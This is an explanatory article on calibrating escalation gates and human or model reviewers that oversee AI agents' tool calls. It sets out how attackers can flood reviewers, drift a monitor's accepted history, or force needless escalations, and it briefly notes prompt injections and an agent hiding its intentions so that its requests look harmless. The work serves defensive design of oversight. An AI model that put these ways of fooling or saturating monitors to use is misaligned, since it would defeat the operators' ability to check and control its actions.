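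Operators can also use the labels from escalated calls before relaxing the gate. Suppose the gate has lowered its allow threshold from 0.01 to 0.005. Reviewers now see every call that scores between those values and can measure how often these calls are harmful. If 300 of them are all harmless, the upper bound on their rate of harm is 1%, and the gate can return to its old threshold. If reviewers keep finding harmful ones, the threshold stays at 0.005 even though no harm is getting through, which prevents the gate from relaxing in the middle of an attack. An attacker could still send harmless calls in that range to build up a good record, so the 300 should come from many users and sessions.

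In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe a system called RiskGate, whose automatic controller may only tighten an agent's limits or stop the agent. They argue that an attacker who can influence what the system observes could otherwise trick it into loosening its thresholds. This rule prevents an attacker from gradually loosening the thresholds, but the effects of false alarms accumulate. If each alarm lowers the allow threshold by 10% and there is one false alarm a week, after a year the threshold is 0.4% of its original value. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar loop, in which strict thresholds block more actions, the blocks look like anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the strict thresholds. A system that can only tighten its thresholds therefore needs a person who can loosen them after an audit.

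An attacker may also want the gate to escalate. *ConfGuard*, the monitor for maintenance agents, counts forced escalation as an attack because it stops the agent from doing useful work. If the rule tightens immediately after a violation, a few deliberate violations can force escalations over thousands of calls.

### Alarms that need no labels

RiskGate also tightens when an agent's behaviour changes, which it can detect without knowing any outcomes. It compares recent behaviour with a reference period using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

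$$D = \sum_i r_i \ln \frac{r_i}{q_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the recent share of events of type $i$ and $q_i$ is the share in the reference period. Suppose an agent's tool calls used to be 80% reads, 15% edits and 5% deletions, and are now 60%, 15% and 25%. The divergence is 0.23. To decide whether that is unusual, the operators simulate many samples from the reference period and see how often chance alone produces a value as large. RiskGate tracks tool calls and transaction outcomes separately and divides the permitted rate of false alarms between them. The same calculation works for a monitor's scores, with score bins as the types.

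The alarm responds to change, whether or not the change is dangerous. A new project with more deletions sets it off, but it misses a harmful call that looks and scores like ordinary traffic. The absence of an alarm is therefore not a reason to reduce caution, and the same is true of Santillana's classifier for spotting changed traffic.

RiskGate runs its checks in a pipeline where each stage can restrict an earlier decision but never loosen it, so an action goes ahead only if every stage allows it. One stage can check sequences, for example, and stop the fifth transfer of $4,800 to the same account even though each transfer looks normal alone. A fault in one stage can't undo a block by another, but needless stops accumulate across stages. If four stages each independently stop 2% of harmless calls, together they stop 7.8%.

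Claude Code's auto mode does the opposite, because its second step can clear a call that the fast filter flagged. As the first section showed, that step removed most of the needless stops but let more dangerous actions through. A pipeline that can only restrict would have missed fewer dangerous actions but kept the needless stops. Marín and Chaudhary haven't yet measured RiskGate's performance, so it is unclear whether its extra stages catch enough harm to justify the extra stops.

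### Monitors that depend on their own past decisions

A monitor that adjusts itself can escalate far more often than its operators planned, even without an attack. *ConfGuard*'s monitor compares each new prediction of a machine's remaining life with the last few predictions it accepted, after allowing for the time that has passed. If the difference is too large, it rejects the prediction and escalates. Later predictions are still compared only with accepted ones, so if the machine's condition really has changed, the comparison is out of date and one rejection can lead to a long run of them.

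The usual calibration method treats each reading as a separate case and assumes that the monitor accepted all the earlier ones, so it doesn't account for how earlier escalations affect later decisions. In a test on 100 simulated aircraft engines with no attacker, the target was to escalate at most 5% of readings. A monitor that used the last five accepted predictions escalated 14.0%, and for the worst tenth of engines it escalated about a third or more.

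The alternative is to run the complete monitor over each engine's whole history and count how often it escalates at different thresholds. The operators then choose the strictest threshold that keeps the average escalation rate within 5%, with a small allowance for the next engine. This method requires the engines to be exchangeable, but not the readings. It reduced the escalation rate to 3.4%. With a history of 30 predictions, the simpler calibration already met the 5% target, with an escalation rate of 2.7%.

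Whole histories are harder to collect, since a 5% target requires at least 19 engines, no matter how many readings each one supplies. In simulated fleets that ran until failure, whole-history calibration cut escalation from 9.8% to 3.3%, but its looser thresholds meant an attacker could cause a false alarm in one step on 12.3% of healthy readings, up from 7.6%. Operators of a tool-call gate could use the same method on recorded sessions, with the automatic adjustment switched on.

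An attacker can also exploit the accepted history. If the attacker shifts the sensor readings a little at a time, each false prediction is accepted and becomes part of the standard for the next one. With a history of 30 predictions, an attacker limited to one step could cause needless maintenance for 4.6% of healthy readings, and a persistent attacker could do so for 63.8%. Raising the permitted escalation rate hardly helped. With a history of five, raising the target from 5% to 20% lowered the persistent attacker's success rate from 86.8% to 77.5%, while the share of clean readings escalated rose from 3.0% to 16.5%. A reference that the attacker cannot influence, such as a fixed set of audited cases, would help.

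### Counting in cases or in seconds

A monitor's caution can relax with each case or over time, and this choice can affect whether the monitor works at all. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied a monitor that keeps a "frustration" score for a programming agent. Setbacks raise the score, which decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm after every action that leaves the score at 0.7 or above. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs, varying the time between actions.

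| Seconds between actions | Runs with any alarm | Alarms in the median run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The agent took the same actions in every row. With gaps of a second or less between actions, the alarm never stopped once it had started, and with gaps of a minute or more it was almost always silent. A much simpler monitor, which adds 0.15 for each error and decays at the same rate, behaved the same way. With 60 seconds between actions, its score can never exceed 0.62, so it would stay silent even if every action failed.

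Modgil also tested a per-action counter that adds 1 for each error and subtracts 0.1 at every step. Its alarms were identical at every speed, but it raised 26 in a typical run of a few dozen actions, too many to be much use for choosing when to step in. An alarm that sounds only when the score first crosses the threshold fired at most three times per run, but its timing did not match when people thought someone should intervene.

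In five live runs with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, the median gap between actions was 1.5 seconds, which is short enough for the monitor to raise constant alarms. Modgil first presented this gap as typical of coding agents and later corrected the claim. A follow-up study found that a commercial system with stronger models acted more slowly, and that in its shorter sessions the monitor had too little evidence to get stuck. The same monitor can fail in opposite ways in two deployments, so operators need to record the time between actions to know which failure to expect.

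The update for $\lambda$ counts cases, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's speed in this way. But at 1.5 seconds per call, 99 safe calls take two and a half minutes, and they could undo the tightening caused by a violation before a reviewer had finished examining it. If the gate loosened with elapsed time instead, an attacker could wait overnight. Counting only audited calls would prevent the gate from loosening during a burst of harmless calls or a quiet night.

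## What more escalation achieves and what it costs reviewers

Every rule that makes a gate more cautious sends its reviewers more cases. The extra reviews prevent harm only if they cover harmful cases that the monitor missed and the reviewers recognise the harm.

### Escalating 92% of cases to stop 99% of attacks

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, measured how much a gate has to escalate to stop prompt injections. They tested three monitors separately as the gate: the two Prompt-Guard detectors from Biswas's test, and Jev, the model that answers with probabilities instead of text. OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.5 reviewed the escalated cases and made the final decision.

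To avoid tuning on the test cases, Lan and colleagues chose the prompts on separate development data, fitted the gates' temperatures on 2,000 labelled cases and the reviewer's on 1,000 others, and changed nothing afterwards. They ran 47,611 test cases from four public benchmarks. Attacks made up 88.2% of these cases, and most came from one benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content.

| Model | AUC | Attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Mean score of missed attacks before scaling |
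|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard, 86M | 0.757 | 93.2% | 0.821 | 0.571 | 0.0107 |
| Prompt-Guard, 22M | 0.714 | 90.8% | 0.801 | 0.607 | 0.0171 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 0.541 | not scaled | 0.1630 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 17.1% | 0.221 | 0.269 | 0.0591 |

The calibration errors are large partly because most of the cases are attacks. A detector that scored every case zero would have an ECE of 0.882. Temperature scaling lowered the larger Prompt-Guard's ECE by 0.25 and raised the mean score of its missed attacks to 0.287, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still missed the same 39,119 attacks.

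Lan and colleagues then escalated more and more cases, starting with the most uncertain, until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks.

| Gate | Cases escalated | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard, 86M | 91.89% | 40.55% |
| Prompt-Guard, 22M | 92.45% | 43.69% |
| Jev | 92.55% | 45.84% |

Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it did not change the Prompt-Guard results. A rule that escalates less when the ECE falls would have escalated fewer cases after scaling, although the gate still needed as much escalation as before. Lan and colleagues took these rates from the test results, so an operator could not have known them in advance.

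A gate that escalates uncertain cases selects scores around the middle of the scale, and escalating more cases widens that band. Suppose it escalates scores between 0.30 and 0.70, and a rise in calibration error widens the band to between 0.20 and 0.80. An attack scored 0.0107, the average for those the larger Prompt-Guard missed, would fall outside even a band from 0.05 to 0.95. A modest increase in escalation therefore adds moderately uncertain cases but still doesn't escalate the confident misses.

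The test set's high share of attacks also explains part of the 92% escalation rate. If the gate decides unescalated cases at a threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt-Guard has to escalate all but 420 of its 39,119 misses to reach the 1% target. That is 81% of the test set, even with a perfect ranking and a perfect reviewer. The minimum would be much lower on traffic with few attacks. Jev missed fewer attacks, so its minimum is 56%, but it had to escalate 92.55%. Most of that difference comes from attacks that Jev confidently scored as harmless, though the reviewer's misses may also contribute.

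The high rate of needless blocks comes mainly from the reviewer. Lan and colleagues had it block anything it scored at or above 0.0527, a threshold chosen to avoid misses. On the cases used to choose this threshold, the reviewer stopped every attack but also blocked 98.6% of the harmless inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocked 13.0% of the harmless test cases and missed 17.1% of the attacks. As a gate escalates more, its results approach those of its reviewer, so with a higher reviewer threshold the gate would have blocked fewer harmless cases but might never have reached the 1% target.

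Lan and colleagues also assign a penalty of 100 to a miss, 1 to a needless block and 0.5 to a review. The three systems then average penalties of between 1.35 and 1.39 per case. Blocking every input without review would average 0.12, because only 11.8% of the cases are harmless. Averages from this mix of cases are therefore a poor guide to penalties in a deployment, as Lan and colleagues warn.

### When escalations exceed the reviewers' capacity

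Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and its reviewers can examine 2,000. The gate normally escalates 1% of calls, or 1,000. After a poor calibration measurement, an automatic rule raises the rate to 5%, or 5,000. Reviewers have time for 1,000 of the 4,000 additional calls, which leaves 3,000 a day unreviewed.

The table gives the daily loss on the 4,000 additional calls. As before, a missed harmful call counts as a loss of 100, a needless block as 5 and a review as 1. We assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes.

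| Policy | Loss if 2% are harmful | Loss if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keep escalation at 1% and allow all 4,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Review 1,000 and allow 3,000 | 7,000 | 31,000 |
| Review 1,000 and block 3,000 | 15,700 | 14,500 |
| Hire enough reviewers for all 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The company could instead let the 3,000 calls wait. After five days the queue would hold 15,000 calls, more than a week's work, and the agents that made them would still be suspended. Waits become long even before the queue overflows. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building checks into AI agents, applies standard queueing theory to escalation. If cases arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day and reviewers can handle $K$, the average wait is at most

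$$\frac{1}{K-\lambda} \text{ days.}$$

With reviewers working around the clock and $K = 2{,}000$, the bound is 7 minutes at 1,800 escalations a day and 72 minutes at 1,980. At 2,000, the expected wait has no limit.

*SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer can decide in time. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more fails if a manager doesn't decide within ten minutes. This is sensible for large payments, but for the 4,000 tool calls with a 2% rate of harm, blocking the calls that reviewers can't get to leads to almost twice the loss of never raising the escalation rate. Blocking those calls is better only when more than 4.8% of them are harmful, which is the same threshold a gate would use if it could only allow or block.

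Allowing the overflow has the opposite weakness, because it removes the protection when the queue is full. A gate can loosen its protection in this way without anyone noticing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes raising a conformal gate's permitted error rate until its escalations fit the review budget. The guarantee still holds, but at the higher error rate. If an operator applies this method to missed harm, anyone who fills the queue also raises the share of harmful calls that the gate may let through.

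Random sampling helps the company choose between blocking and allowing the calls that reviewers don't reach. Suppose reviewers draw their 1,000 calls at random from the 4,000. If 20 are harmful, the estimated rate is 2% and the gate should allow the rest, but if 100 are harmful, it should block the rest. Random sampling also prevents an attacker from predicting which calls will be reviewed, whereas a queue filled in order of arrival can be full before the harmful call comes.

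The company can also reduce the number of calls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When escalations exceed it, the paper recommends slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Pausing agents delays their work, but no call goes ahead or fails just because the queue is full.

### Reviewers who miss more as the load grows

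Reviewers make mistakes, and they may make more as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They also added little to the classifier, stopping only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often need changes.

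Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue was longer. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the study did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, some of the additional approvals were correct.

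Other evidence suggests why people stop reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

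Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ cases. After that, the catch rate $r$ falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of cases reviewed so far. With $C = 25$, the reviewer reaches 20% at the 65th case, just below the 21% at which escalation starts to be worthwhile for the tool-call gate.

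Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be hard to judge. With $C = 25$, the fewest dangerous actions got through (42%) when the gate escalated 64% of all actions. When it escalated everything, 57% got through. This result follows from the assumed curve, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers, not as a finding about them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds similar curves into training, so that whether the model defers depends partly on the expert's workload.

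Suppose the 1,000 calls the company normally escalates include 50 harmful ones, and the 4,000 additional calls include 80. If reviewers with enough time catch 90% of the 50, they stop 45 harmful calls. If they rush through all 5,000 calls, they have to catch at least 35% of the 130 harmful ones to stop as many. At 30% they stop only 39, so the company has paid for 4,000 more reviews and six more harmful calls get through.

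Operators can measure the catch rate by planting known harmful cases among the real ones, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. This rate is the share $s$ in the earlier threshold formula for reviewers who make mistakes. Measuring it at several workloads would show roughly where more escalation starts to do harm.

### Better prompts take longer to read

Reviewers also miss harm when a request doesn't contain the evidence they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent built the file from data that the user had forbidden it to send.

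Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a display that stated the combined consequence and linked it to the earlier steps. The new display also raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds and lowered approval of harmless requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. With a plain log of the same facts, people approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, so most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The difference between the log and the new display could be due to chance.

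At these speeds, reviewers need about nine hours for 2,000 conventional prompts. In that time they could finish about 980 of the fuller prompts, or about half the queue. If harmful calls are split evenly between the two halves and the gate allows any call that nobody reviews, reviewers stop 45% of the harmful calls with conventional prompts and 37% with the fuller ones. They stop more with the fuller prompts only if the half they see contains more than 59% of the harmful calls. Unless the company hires more reviewers, the value of the fuller prompts therefore depends on how well the monitor ranks the calls.

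### Flooding the reviewers on purpose

An attacker can send many harmless requests that need review and hide a harmful one among them. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) calls this an oversight saturation attack, and the software security non-profit OWASP lists it among the threats to AI agents. In Turan's simulation, a gate that escalated 88% of routine actions let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A gate that escalated 26% withstood the attack up to about 100 harmless actions. After 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either gate.

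A gate that adjusts itself to calibration error makes it easier to flood reviewers with harmless requests. Without an automatic rule, the attacker has to supply all of those requests. With one, the attacker may only need to send some inputs that the monitor scores badly and that end up in the labelled sample. These raise the measured error, and the gate starts escalating other people's calls. In the company's case, the rule adds 4,000 ordinary calls a day to the queue, and the attacker has to add only the harmful one. OWASP recommends thresholds that adjust human oversight to risk and confidence, but an attacker who can influence the estimates of risk and confidence can also influence the reviewers' workload.

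Capping how far the rule can raise escalation, based on reviewers' measured capacity, would contain the damage. Operators can also reserve some review time for irreversible actions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors are very costly, gives each verified submitter an allowance and attaches a cost to anything beyond it. The allowance stops one account from filling the queue, but it doesn't help when the rule escalates everyone's calls.

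### Reporting escalation as a cost

A gate can avoid nearly all mistakes by deciding few requests itself. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) tested ways of deciding who may use a protected resource, on an artificial policy they wrote themselves. One gate, which decided only when its confidence reached 0.95, denied just 0.005% of legitimate requests but escalated 75.7% of them.

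Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore report denials and escalations separately. To compare gates, they add the denial rate to $\lambda$ times the escalation rate, where $\lambda$ is the weight of an escalation relative to a needless denial. The table compares three of their gates this way. The third combines learned predictions with access rules and a fixed list of forbidden requests, and it never escalates.

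| Gate | Legitimate requests denied | Legitimate requests escalated | Cost at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Cost at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides at a confidence of 0.95 | 0.01% | 75.7% | 0.076 | 0.378 |
| Decides at a confidence of 0.70 | 1.6% | 30.4% | 0.047 | 0.168 |
| Never escalates | 7.7% | 0% | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Among the gates that wrongly granted at most 2% of illegitimate requests, a gate that escalates had the lowest loss when $\lambda$ was below about 0.21, and the gate that never escalates had the lowest loss above that. The tool-call example assigns a loss of 1 to a review and 5 to a needless block, so $\lambda$ is 0.2, close to that threshold. A small error in the loss assigned to a review could therefore lead the operator to choose the wrong kind of gate.

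Accuracy on the cases that a gate decides can mislead in the same way. *UniGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model that pass uncertain cases to a reviewer. The version trained without a calibration objective scored well on the cases it decided, but it decided only about two-fifths of all cases. The calibrated version decided about three-quarters. Better calibration reduced the number of reviews here because a confidence threshold chosen on development data worked more as intended on the test data.

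### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger guard

The reviewer can be another model, which avoids reviewer fatigue. In a guardrail cascade, a small guard scores every input and passes uncertain ones to a larger guard. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports tests of 18 guards on ten benchmarks. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 6% to 28%, and recalibration reduced it to less than 2.5% in most cases. A cascade of a 2-billion-parameter guard and an 8-billion-parameter guard came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

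If the compute a guard uses is proportional to its size, the small guard adds 25% of the large guard's compute to every case. A 55% saving then means that about 20% of cases went on to the large guard. The gates in Lan and colleagues' study formed the same kind of cascade with GPT-5.5, but they had to pass 92% of attacks on to it. The larger Prompt-Guard took 0.04 seconds per case and GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds, so a cascade that passes on nearly every case loses almost all of its speed advantage.

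A cascade also fails to catch harmful cases that the small guard confidently labels safe, because it never escalates them to the large guard. These misses could account for the entire one-point loss in accuracy. On a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, they would then make up 2% of the harmful cases.

### OpenAI's automatic approval system

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit a project's files but can't freely use the network. It used to need the user's approval to leave the sandbox, unless the user had switched the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent, based on GPT-5.4, decides whether to give approval in the user's place.

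In an example of how a reviewing agent is used inside OpenAI, Codex took 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside the sandbox and asked to leave it for the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of those requests and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

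The system escalates actions based on what they can reach, not on a monitor's confidence. A harmful action that crosses the sandbox boundary therefore goes to the reviewing agent even if a poorly calibrated monitor would have scored it near zero. The agent does not review harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

The reviewing agent can still make mistakes. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of harmful actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the tests included other kinds, such as attempts to delete files. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional misses were not serious. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because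 it could make its requests look harmless.

Some decisions depend on information that only the user has. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode's classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. A second model with the same transcript has no better evidence of what the user meant, but the user can answer at once if the prompt shows what the agent is about to overwrite.
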